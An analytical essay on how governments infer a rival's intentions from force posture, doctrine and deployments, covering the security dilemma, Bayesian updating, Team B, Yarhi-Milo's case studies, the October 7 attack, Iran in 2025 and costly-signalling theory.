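# Inferring a Rival's Intentions from Force Posture, Doctrine and Deployment

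## Capability, intention, posture and doctrine

Governments have long tried to infer a rival's intentions from its military forces. The weapons alone are a weak guide, since most of them are about equally useful for attack and defense. Where a state puts its weapons, what it stores beside them and what it trains their crews to do may be a better guide. Scholars disagree about how much an observer can learn from such evidence, and some, such as Rosato (2014) in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, hold that nothing in a state's behavior is a reliable basis for judging its intentions.

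An armored division might spend one year in barracks several hundred kilometers from the border, with its ammunition in depots that would take days to empty. In a later year it might be a short drive from the border, next to fuel stocks, field hospitals and bridging units (engineers who carry ready-made spans for crossing rivers). It has the same number of tanks in both years, but the second arrangement makes it more likely that its government plans to attack. An army that expects only to stop an invader at a river has little need of bridges, and few governments pay to keep field hospitals staffed for long unless they expect wounded. The move does not prove a plan to attack, because a defender also has wounded and would need bridges to drive the invader back across the river. Much of the debate about inferring rivals' intentions is over how much more likely such a move makes an attack.

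### What a state can do and what it plans to do

Capability is what a state can do with its forces, and intention is what it plans to do. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence services judge adversaries, ties political intentions to a state's foreign policy plans toward the status quo. It distinguishes them from motives, which are the state's reasons for wanting to preserve or change the status quo.

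The difference between motive and intention matters in practice. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article that much of the later debate builds on, Jervis (1978) writes that Japan drove into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to secure supplies it would need in wartime. Japan intended conquest whatever its motive, and the countries in its path faced the same threat, but the motive affects what might have prevented it. Jervis argues that if some authority could have guaranteed Japan's access to those supplies, this reason for seizing territory would have disappeared.

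Yarhi-Milo sorts intentions into three kinds. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power beyond their borders, and status quo states want only to keep the position they have. Opportunistic states would like a change in their favor and may have plans ready for it, but they do not act while they expect to lose too much by it. They are the hardest to identify, because their forces may look just like those of a status quo state as long as the other side stays strong.

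Force posture is the way a state organizes, bases, supplies, exercises and readies its forces. In the example, the posture changed between the two years while the inventory stayed the same. Posture still overlaps with capability, because with fuel and bridges at hand, the division can do things within a week that it could not do from its barracks. The observer sees only that the state is spending resources to be able to attack soon, and must guess why.

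Doctrine is the set of principles by which a military plans and trains to fight, and it may differ from the doctrine its government declares. Suppose a government announces that its army will fight only on home soil. Summers spent digging positions and rehearsing withdrawals would fit that announcement. Summers spent crossing rivers and seizing airfields would contradict it, and this training would be a better guide than the announcement to what the soldiers could carry out on the first day of a war. *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, a chapter of Yarhi-Milo's later book, treats military doctrine as a separate basis for inference, alongside capabilities and behavior.

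Present intentions, the plans a state holds now, also differ from future intentions, the plans it will hold after reconsidering. Jervis concedes that posture provides little evidence of future intentions. Leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, and plans can change when leaders change their minds, governments fall or new opportunities arise. Even a state whose forces show that it is peaceful today may become aggressive later, and its neighbors know this.

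A state may wish to redraw a border over the next decade, or it may have ordered its forces to cross that border within weeks. The wish would show, if at all, in what the state builds and practices over years, while the order would show in what it moves. In *Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner describe how the problem of detecting such an order looked to the National Indications Center, an American office that watched for an attack by the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They distinguish tactical warning from strategic warning. Tactical warning comes from mechanical detection devices once the attack is in motion, and it leaves a few hours at most. Strategic warning comes before the strike, and analysts have to derive it from an estimate of the enemy's intentions as well as his actions, using a great deal of material that is hard to quantify.

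### When the same arms serve attack and defense

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A government that moves a division forward out of fear, for example, will frighten the government across the border. Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors.

Jervis's main example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees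 that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but he argues that the British often overlooked something obvious to the Germans, which was that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could stop Germany's trade and cut off its colonies.

In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on how well an observer can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defense. The second factor is called offense-defense distinguishability, though he writes of "differentiation". Together, the two factors give four possible worlds.

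| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the arms that aggressors buy, and crises reward whoever strikes first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find policies that leave each of them secure |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, though aggression is still possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable |

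Jervis thinks that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left corner and that most of history has resembled the top right. In the top right corner, the kinds of weapons a state buys reveal little about its aims, so his second judgment is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer intentions from arms. The amount a state spends is still evidence, but a state that arms heavily may only be frightened, and may disarm if others conciliate it. Treating such a state as an aggressor could create the conflict that everyone feared.

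Where offensive and defensive postures do differ, the gains are large. Peaceful states can recognize one another, and they get warning of aggression because an aggressor must first acquire and deploy offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to hide. Governments do reason this way. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the further armaments could be for. At the London naval conference of 1930, the Japanese spokesman made a similar inference about the United States. Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but Washington would allow only 60. He took this refusal as a sign that the Americans wanted to keep the possibility of attacking.

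Chamberlain's suspicion was sound. The Japanese case is harder to judge. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that does not understand why its own forces look threatening will see no innocent reason for the other side's response.

Delegates to the disarmament talks between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, and largely failed. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Sir John Simon, then the British foreign secretary, replied that even without a fine line, practical people could tell that some things lay well to one side or the other. Jervis leans toward Simon's view and uses mobility as the test. A purely defensive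 weapon, such as a fortress or a fixed gun, can keep the enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land. A committee of military experts at one of the interwar conferences also counted armaments as defensive if they could move only after a long delay. By that standard, the division in its distant barracks is somewhat more defensive, though its tanks are as mobile as ever.

The test leaves many cases unclear. Tanks led the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French armored reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, although such missiles seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range. Peaceful states may want offensive forces to retake lost ground, to honor a promise to an ally, or to seize territory from an enemy that will not otherwise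 make peace. Aggressors also want fortifications. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany to help them, and would change their foreign policies accordingly.

Technology can make a state's forces more or less revealing of its intentions, as Jervis shows with the nuclear forces of the 1970s. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so buying more of them revealed very little about a state's intentions. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate at the time to hit many military targets, and they were no use for finding other submarines. A state that hoped to destroy its rival's missile submarines needed anti-submarine forces, which an observer could watch for. But that evidence was also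 ambiguous, since the United States wanted anti-submarine forces to protect shipping to Europe in a long conventional war as well.

### Signals and indices

Much of what a government shows its rivals is deliberate. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state says or does to convey its intentions. Signals are easy to send, so honest and dishonest governments can both use them. An index is evidence that an observer trusts because the other side seems unable or unlikely to manipulate it. Snyder's survey of Jervis's work, *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes indices as too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder adds that later scholars call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals."

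A costly signal is an act that a state with different aims would find too burdensome to imitate. It corresponds only loosely to Jervis's index, because a state wants others to see its costly signals but may want to hide an index, such as the field hospitals in the woods behind the division.

Whether something counts as an index also depends on what the observer believes. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of riots in a rival's cities. An observer who believes that governments start wars abroad to distract people from trouble at home will take the riots as an index of coming aggression, and one the rival is unlikely to have staged. An observer who does not hold that theory will not draw that inference. Similarly, an analyst who thinks armies bring bridging units forward only when they mean to advance will be alarmed to see them, while one who knows that the rival's army takes them on every summer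 exercise will consider them routine.

An index can also become unreliable. A government that learns its rival counts field hospitals can put the surgeons in existing barracks when it plans an attack, or pitch empty tents when it only wants to frighten the rival. Snyder credits the 1970 book with examining this manipulation of indices too.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose that before any news of the division arrives, an observer puts the chance that a rival is hostile at 20 percent. This is the prior. Satellite pictures then show the bridging units, and the observer judges that a hostile state would be twice as likely as a peaceful one to send them forward. That factor of two is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the rival is hostile divided by its probability if the rival is not.

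To see what it does to the 20 percent, imagine a hundred such rivals, 20 of them hostile and 80 peaceful. Say that 60 percent of the hostile ones would move bridging units to the border, and 30 percent of the peaceful ones. That makes 12 hostile states and 24 peaceful states with bridges at the border, 36 in all. Twelve out of 36 is a third, so the chance of hostility has risen from 20 percent to about 33. The same sum is shorter in odds:

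prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or one chance in three.

Only the ratio of the two figures affects the answer. Figures of 6 percent and 3 percent would also have given a third, so an event is not strong evidence just because it is rare or dramatic. Hostile and peaceful states with a land border buy tanks about equally, so buying them has a ratio near one and leaves the observer's estimate at about 20 percent. A speech about peaceful aims also has a ratio near one if both kinds of state would give it. Offense-defense distinguishability can be described in the same terms. The likelihood ratio of a rival's deployments is close to one where offensive and defensive postures look alike, and can be very large or very small where they differ.

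A factor of two is modest and leaves the observer thinking that the rival is probably peaceful. Moving from 20 percent to 80 would take a ratio of 16. A second observer who began at 50 percent and accepted the same ratio for the same pictures would arrive at 67 percent. The two would then disagree about whether the rival is more likely hostile than not, though neither has made a mistake. Yarhi-Milo points out that Bayesian models, the formal name for this kind of updating, do not require people to begin with the same beliefs.

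The factor of two is a judgment, since there are few comparable divisions whose governments' plans later became known. Ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If bridges, fuel and hospitals each had a ratio of two and were each sent to the border by a separate decision, together they would multiply the odds by eight and raise the first observer's estimate from 20 percent to 67 percent. If one order always moves all three, whatever the government intends, the fuel and hospitals add no evidence beyond the bridges, and the observer's estimate stays at 33 percent.

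## Judging a threat by capabilities or by intentions in intelligence practice

One rule among soldiers and intelligence officers for dealing with uncertain intentions is to plan against what a rival can do, not what it may want. A government making a capabilities-based assessment works out the harm a rival's forces could do and prepares to meet it. In an intentions-based assessment, the government also judges how likely the rival is to attack, and prepares less where it thinks an attack is improbable.

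One reason to judge a threat by capabilities is that forces are easier to observe than plans. Yarhi-Milo quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who notes that armies live in identifiable garrisons, have to exercise from time to time and are too large to hide. She also quotes George Tenet, a former Director of Central Intelligence, who said that intelligence is "better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them." Another reason is that forces change more slowly than plans. A cabinet can decide on war in an afternoon, but its neighbor needs years to raise and train new divisions and may start too late if it waits for proof of hostility. John Mearsheimer, a theorist of great-power rivalry, goes further and argues that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions because no authority stands above them.

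The main defect of judging threats by capabilities alone is that it treats an ally and an enemy with equal arsenals as equal threats. French missile submarines could destroy many American cities, yet the United States does not plan its forces around a French attack. Suppose a state's ally and its enemy could each do it the same damage, and the chance of their doing so is one in a thousand for the ally and one in ten for the enemy. The expected damage, which is the damage multiplied by its chance, is a hundred times greater from the enemy. In practice, planners avoid this defect by first deciding which states to plan against, and that decision is a judgment of intentions.

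Estimates of capabilities also depend on judgments of intention. To estimate how many missiles a rival will have in ten years, an analyst must make assumptions about why the rival wants them. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions, and did not always notice that this reasoning was circular.

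### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown steadily for a decade, and American agencies disagreed about what the growth meant. They recorded their joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative papers American intelligence produces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, found weaknesses in the estimate of Soviet strategic forces. In April 1976, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the board again proposed "competitive analysis", in which outside experts would write a rival estimate from the same secret data. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed.

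One outside team studied Soviet air defenses, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third Soviet strategic aims. The third team caused the controversy and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. The CIA memorandum *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists those who came on August 18: William Van Cleave, Seymour Weiss, Paul Wolfowitz and two generals, John Vogt and Daniel Graham. A third general, Jasper Welch, arrived after the meeting had ended. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, who later joined.

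The team finished its report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, in December 1976. Its main criticism was that the official estimates neglected Soviet aims. According to the team, analysts had counted what satellites and other sensors could measure but paid little attention to what Soviet leaders and officers wrote about war. When analysts did discuss aims, they assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and would be content with enough missiles to retaliate. The team called this error mirror-imaging.

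To infer Soviet aims, the team began with doctrine. Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as something an army should prepare to fight and win, and the team believed they meant it. It then considered Soviet programs together: large missiles that could threaten American silos, hardened command posts, shelters for civilians, air defenses, and the Backfire, a new bomber whose range the agencies disputed. Each program had an innocent explanation, but the team thought that together they fitted the aim of being able to win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report with a sympathetic introduction, repeats the complaint that official analysts viewed each weapons program in isolation.

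The complaint has some merit, but the team's method had the opposite fault. If all these programs came from the same habit of caution in the Soviet general staff, the team was counting one piece of evidence several times.

The doctrine was also weaker evidence than the team supposed. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a retrospective written ten years later, recalls that a senior American official, asked about emerging victorious from a nuclear war, said that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. If officials of a status quo power say this too, then an aggressive power is only slightly more likely than a status quo power to have a doctrine of prevailing.

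Several of the team's claims turned out wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. It saw no sign that a weak economy would restrain Soviet strategic programs, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from 1976 onward, the year of the report. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the navy might have done so unnoticed. This was bad reasoning whatever the Soviet navy possessed, because if finding such a system would have made the team more suspicious, not finding one should have made it a little less so.

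The central claim, that Soviet leaders sought the ability to win a nuclear war, is harder to settle, because a government can prepare to fight such a war while dreading it. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, but it found that the outsiders had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also thought their work was less useful than it might have been, partly because the team studying Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. A member who thought the Soviet Union was merely frightened might have asked what a frightened state's programs would look like.

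The draft CIA memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) set out to decide whether readers should discard the B Team's report or take it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction." The report was useful as a criticism of method but poor as a forecast of Soviet forces. The official analysts who kept counting Soviet forces did not do well either. Yarhi-Milo writes that American intelligence overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending in the 1980s, and that this contributed to its overstating Soviet hostility.

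### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

Team B disagreed with the CIA over how analysts should judge intentions. Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have actually judged them, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and on interviews with former officials. Her cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939 and the US view of the Soviet Union under Carter from 1977 to 1980 and during Reagan's second term from 1985 to 1988.

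She compared three hypotheses. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from the size of a rival's forces and how fast those forces grow or shrink compared with the observers' own. Under the behavior thesis, they look to costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one, or joining a binding institution. Under her own proposal, the selective attention thesis, leaders and intelligence services notice different things. Leaders trust vivid information, above all their impressions of the people they meet, and evidence that fits their existing theories. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the rival's military inventory.

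She could use arms control to tell the theses apart. If an observer's opinion of a rival improves when the rival signs a treaty, that supports the behavior thesis. If it improves only once the weapons are gone, that supports the capabilities thesis. In each case she checked whether opinions changed when a thesis predicted they would, and whether officials gave the matching reasons in their own papers. Two of the cases should have strongly favored theses that competed with hers. Germany rearmed so fast in the 1930s that British leaders had every reason to judge it by its military buildup, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, made such large concessions to reassure the West that the behavior thesis ought to explain the American response.

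The intelligence services judged the German threat by Germany's forces. Britain's Chiefs of Staff tied the likelihood of war to German readiness. Late in 1937 they doubted that German generals would think their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin came closer in November 1938, when he reported that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939. Counting forces made the Chiefs less worried than they should have been, because they assumed that Hitler would wait until his forces met the Chiefs' own standards of readiness.

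During the Carter administration, American agencies reasoned in a similar way about the Soviet Union. The State Department's analysts and the CIA thought Soviet leaders were opportunistic, while the Defense Department's analysts thought they were expansionist, but all of them based their judgments on Soviet military strength. Agencies that considered Soviet forces weaker also considered Soviet aims more moderate, and they rarely mentioned what Soviet troops were doing in Africa.

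Carter and his senior advisers judged Soviet intentions by evidence other than military capabilities. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. It left out Soviet military capabilities, although the build-up would have helped his hawkish case. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, read Soviet interventions in Africa differently, as attempts to exploit opportunities. Carter wavered until Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and then concluded that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. Carter's reaction was partly personal, because he believed he had reached an understanding with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, in Vienna six months earlier.

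Neville Chamberlain's trust in Hitler is the best-known case of this kind. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Other ministers pointed to Hitler's record of broken promises. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. He drew on Hitler's writings, German speeches, broadcasts and teaching, and the militarization of German society. The Chiefs of Staff then still ranked Germany as the weaker power.

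On offense-defense distinguishability, Yarhi-Milo found that whether a rival's weapons were offensive or defensive had little effect on leaders' judgments in these periods. She also tests military doctrine in her later book. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, the doctrine thesis, like the capabilities and behavior theses, fails to explain why leaders and intelligence services reached different assessments. The review also quotes her conclusion that British leaders "rarely relied on the scope or nature" of the German build-up as their main evidence of Germany's political aims.

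A state might redesign its army at great expense to reassure a rival and find that the rival's leaders do not notice. Yarhi-Milo points out that their intelligence service probably would notice, but in her cases leaders made little use of its estimates when they judged intentions. Her finding concerns what observers paid attention to, so it leaves open how much posture could reveal to an observer who did look. She explicitly sets aside whether the observers were right.

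The gap between leaders and analysts was widest in the Reagan case. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and still thought it expansionist until mid-1987. By the spring of 1988 he and George Shultz, his secretary of state, had changed their minds. They cited the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections and independent courts. Reagan also cited his liking for Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits. He was impressed when people on lists he had handed over privately began to receive exit permits.

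None of this fits the capabilities thesis, because the American defense establishment believed throughout these years that Soviet military power was growing. Intelligence analysts continued to see Soviet aims as hostile. They described Gorbachev's proposals as tactics to gain time for the Soviet economy, and revised their view of Soviet aims only in mid-1989, after he had announced deep cuts in his forces in Europe. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

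Reagan's example does not show that leaders should trust their instincts over their analysts, because Chamberlain relied on the same sort of evidence and it misled him. Costly acts did not persuade everyone either. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, saw the same withdrawal from Afghanistan and concessions on missiles, but held that Soviet aims had not changed.

The division of labor may also partly explain the contrast between leaders and services. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff had less reason to write about anything but forces. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this prevents firm conclusions about the British services. All three cases also involve a democracy judging a non-democratic government, because the records of other governments are too thin for the same kind of study.

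### The attack of October 7, 2023

In February 2025 the Israeli army published its inquiries into the Hamas attack from Gaza. Shapira (2025), a retired colonel of Israeli military intelligence, draws on them and on Israeli reporting in *Early Warning Revisited*, a study he wrote for the army's own research center. He treats the information as preliminary.

In 2022 Israel's intelligence services obtained a Hamas plan for a large cross-border attack, which they called Jericho Wall. Military intelligence officers judged it "imaginary" because they thought Hamas's military wing could not carry it out. Israel's political leaders, commanders and intelligence agencies also agreed that Hamas did not want a war. They thought the fighting of May 2021 had taught Hamas how much it would lose in a war, and that a new barrier above and below ground had made raids pointless. Israel let Qatari money into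 Gaza and let thousands of Gazans work in Israel because it believed Hamas shared its interest in quiet. Meanwhile, Hamas leaders repeatedly said in public that they meant to attack.

Israel was wrong about both Hamas's capabilities and its intentions, and each mistake made the other harder to notice. Officers who believed that Hamas was deterred had little reason to check whether its fighters could cross the fence in large numbers. If they also believed that the fighters couldn't, they could dismiss Hamas's speeches as talk.

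Under the capabilities rule, Israel would have set aside the belief that Hamas was deterred. It would have tested the plan against what Hamas had, including trained fighters, explosives and ways over the fence, and always kept enough troops near Gaza to stop such an attack, even in quiet periods. That would probably have saved many lives, but only if the army had assessed Hamas's capabilities correctly. The army's worst case before the attack was a ground assault through about eight points on the border, according to an officer who briefed reporters on the inquiries, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

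The rule would also have been hard to sustain. Israel depends on reservists, who cannot stand guard all year. Shapira quotes a 2019 proposal by Gadi Eizenkot, a former chief of the general staff, and Gabi Siboni, who wrote that timely warning "eliminates the need for constant readiness". Israel's services rated their ability to give such warning of a Hamas offensive as high. If Israel had ranked its enemies by capability alone, it would have put Hezbollah in Lebanon, a much stronger force, well ahead of Hamas and kept its best troops in the north. The head of research in military intelligence expected an attack from the north.

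Israel made an intentions-based assessment of Hamas, and it failed. The same evidence could have supported a better one. Hamas would have kept the border fairly quiet, accepted the money and welcomed the work permits whether it was deterred or preparing a surprise attack, so the likelihood ratio of all three was close to one. The plan and the speeches deserved more weight, though armies write many plans that they never use. On this assessment, Israel should have treated a large attack as a serious possibility and looked for preparations that a deterred Hamas would have had no reason to make.

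Shapira argues that the failure began before Israel missed the signs of the final night. He uses a distinction from the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's work on Israel's surprise in the 1973 war. In a situational surprise, the victim thought an attack possible but misjudged its time or place. In a fundamental surprise, the victim learns that its picture of itself and its enemy was false. During 2023, military intelligence and the Shabak, Israel's internal security service, warned the government that Israeli deterrence was weakening in general, but they seem not to have applied the warning to Gaza. Shapira wants intelligence officers and commanders to work together to test their beliefs about Israel and its enemies, which they could do whether they judge threats by capabilities or by intentions.

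### Iran in 2025

Iran's capability was hardly in dispute. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms at 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the stock. Iran had already done most of the work of enriching that material from natural uranium to weapons grade.

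Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March 2025 that American agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had begun taking steps to turn the uranium into weapons. Asked a few days later about Gabbard's testimony, President Trump said that he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22.

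Gabbard's and Trump's statements could both be true, because a country can be very close to a bomb without having decided to build one. Much of the public argument nevertheless treated them as contradictory. Netanyahu's claim did conflict with the American judgment, because he was describing a plan already under way.

A government following the capabilities rule would have treated Iran as a state that could have a weapon soon after choosing to, and would have tried to remove or destroy the uranium whatever Khamenei had decided. The rule does not settle whether to do this by bombing or by agreement. It also does not distinguish allies from rivals. Japan keeps several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, enough for a large number of weapons, and Washington does not consider bombing it. The United States treats the two countries differently because of a judgment about their intentions,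 based partly on Iran's past weapons work and its hostility to Israel.

An intentions-based assessment would have supported continuing to watch for a decision to build a weapon, keeping the inspectors in place and trying to make that decision less attractive. An attack might push Iran toward building one. But waiting risked leaving too little time to respond, because turning 60 percent uranium into weapons-grade material could take weeks, although building a usable weapon would take longer. A government could safely wait only if it was confident of learning about a decision early enough to act on it, and Israel had little of that confidence left less than two years after October 7. The strikes did not show which reading of Khamenei was correct, since they changed the circumstances of his choice.

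## Why posture can say more than declarations

Declarations of peaceful aims are weak evidence of a rival's intentions, because peaceful and hostile governments can both make them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes the same point about threats. If certain words could convince an opponent that a leader was serious, leaders who were bluffing would use them too, and the opponent would have no reason to believe them. Words are more credible when the speaker must deal with the same audience again and would suffer for having lied.

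The case for relying on posture has two premises. The first is that a state loses little by making a promise. The second is that a hostile state would lose far more than a peaceful one from some changes of posture, usually because they remove a chance to attack that only the hostile state values. If both are true, such a change is better evidence of peaceful aims than a promise. Yoder (2026) says in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal can be credible even if an honest state loses nothing by sending it, as long as a dishonest state would lose a lot.

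### Withdrawing the bridging units

Suppose a government has bridging units near the river that separates it from a neighbor, and is thinking of moving them to the interior. It would lose 2, in whatever units it uses to compare gains and losses, because it must build new barracks and would be slower to counterattack an invader. It would gain 5 because the neighbor would become less hostile. A peaceful government would gain 3 overall, so it withdraws the units. An aggressor would have the same gain and loss, but would also lose the option of a quick attack across the river, which it values at 10. It would end up 7 worse off, so it keeps the units at the border. A neighbor who sees the units leave can therefore conclude that the government is peaceful.

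That conclusion depends on how long the units would take to return. If they could return within weeks, before the neighbor had strengthened its side of the river, an aggressor would lose only 1 by sending them away. It would gain 2 overall, so it would imitate the gesture.

| | Reduced hostility | Cost of the move | Attack option lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful state | +5 | −2 | 0 | +3 |
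| Aggressor, if the units cannot return quickly | +5 | −2 | −10 | −7 |
| Aggressor, if the units can return within weeks | +5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

Reversal time is the time a state needs to undo a restraint or a change of posture. It matters relative to the time the neighbor needs to notice and respond. A withdrawal that takes three months to undo is a real sacrifice for an aggressor whose neighbor can man its defenses in two weeks, but a small one if the neighbor needs a year. An army that moves its bridging trucks 300 kilometers inland can easily drive them back, but if it scraps the bridges and discharges the engineers, it would have to buy new equipment and train new crews.

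The reward can change too. A neighbor who knows that an aggressor would make the same gesture has no reason to become less hostile, and then nobody earns the 5. The gesture separates peaceful governments from aggressors only under this condition:

cost to a peaceful state < reward < cost to an aggressor

If withdrawing forces means giving up an attack option worth 10 to an aggressor, any reward between 2 and 12 will persuade only a peaceful government to withdraw. If the withdrawal is easily reversed and the aggressor loses only 1, the reward has to fall between 2 and 3. A neighbor who offered a small concession worth 2.5 would then learn more than one who offered 5, because only a peaceful government would withdraw for the smaller concession. Nobody can measure such values that finely, so in practice gestures that a state can undo quickly are poor evidence.

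Some peaceful governments will keep their bridges out of caution or habit, and an aggressor that does not plan to fight for ten years may send its bridges away now. Suppose that 20 of a hundred rivals are hostile and 80 are peaceful, and that 30 percent of the peaceful ones and 5 percent of the hostile ones withdraw their bridges. Then 24 peaceful states and one hostile state withdraw them, so a withdrawal lowers the chance that a rival is hostile from 20 percent to 4 percent. Of the 75 states that keep their bridges, 19 are hostile, or about 25 percent. Keeping the bridges is therefore only weak evidence of hostile aims, even though withdrawing them is strong evidence of peaceful ones.

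### Sunk costs, tied hands and two other kinds

Much of the theory of costly signals grew out of the study of threats. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by doing something costly beforehand, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating a cost that they will suffer only if they do not follow through. His example of tied hands is audience costs, the punishment that a domestic audience inflicts on a leader who makes a public commitment and then abandons it. Honest leaders and bluffers both bear sunk costs, but only leaders who break their word bear audience costs.

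In the bridging example, the cost of 2 is sunk. Losing the option to attack works more like tied hands, since it hurts only a government that would have attacked.

Military moves often both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization also makes victory more likely, so fighting becomes more attractive compared with backing down. Bluffing is possible in his model, but not in models where military moves only sink costs or only tie hands. He also finds that both sides can mobilize to the point where each prefers war to giving way. A state that moves troops to show its resolve may therefore make war more likely, even though it hoped to avoid one.

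In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. He classifies costs by whether the state incurs them now or later, and by whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards. In December 2017 he tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z left a disputed territory. The threat involved one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

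| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example | Average rating at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a base abroad | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | Running and guarding the base | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of it if it does | Building shelters before a war | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |
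| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it does not | A public threat that voters expect it to carry out | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |

High costs made threats more credible when they were sunk, reducible (recoverable by fighting) or incurred only if the threat was not carried out. The result for installment costs was weaker. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. Quek thinks that low costs of the other kinds may have made the threat look half-hearted.

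The ratings for threats that cost nothing range from 3.11 to 4.45 across the different kinds of cost, although zero cost is the same for every kind. The wording of the scenarios probably affected the answers, so comparisons between kinds of cost are unreliable. The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats by imaginary countries, and the experiment did not test reassurance.

Installment costs matter for posture because a government must keep paying for most of what an observer can see. Quek estimates that the United States spends about $260 million a year to keep nuclear weapons at a single base in Europe. But a future government can stop paying, so an observer should give less weight to money a rival has not yet spent.

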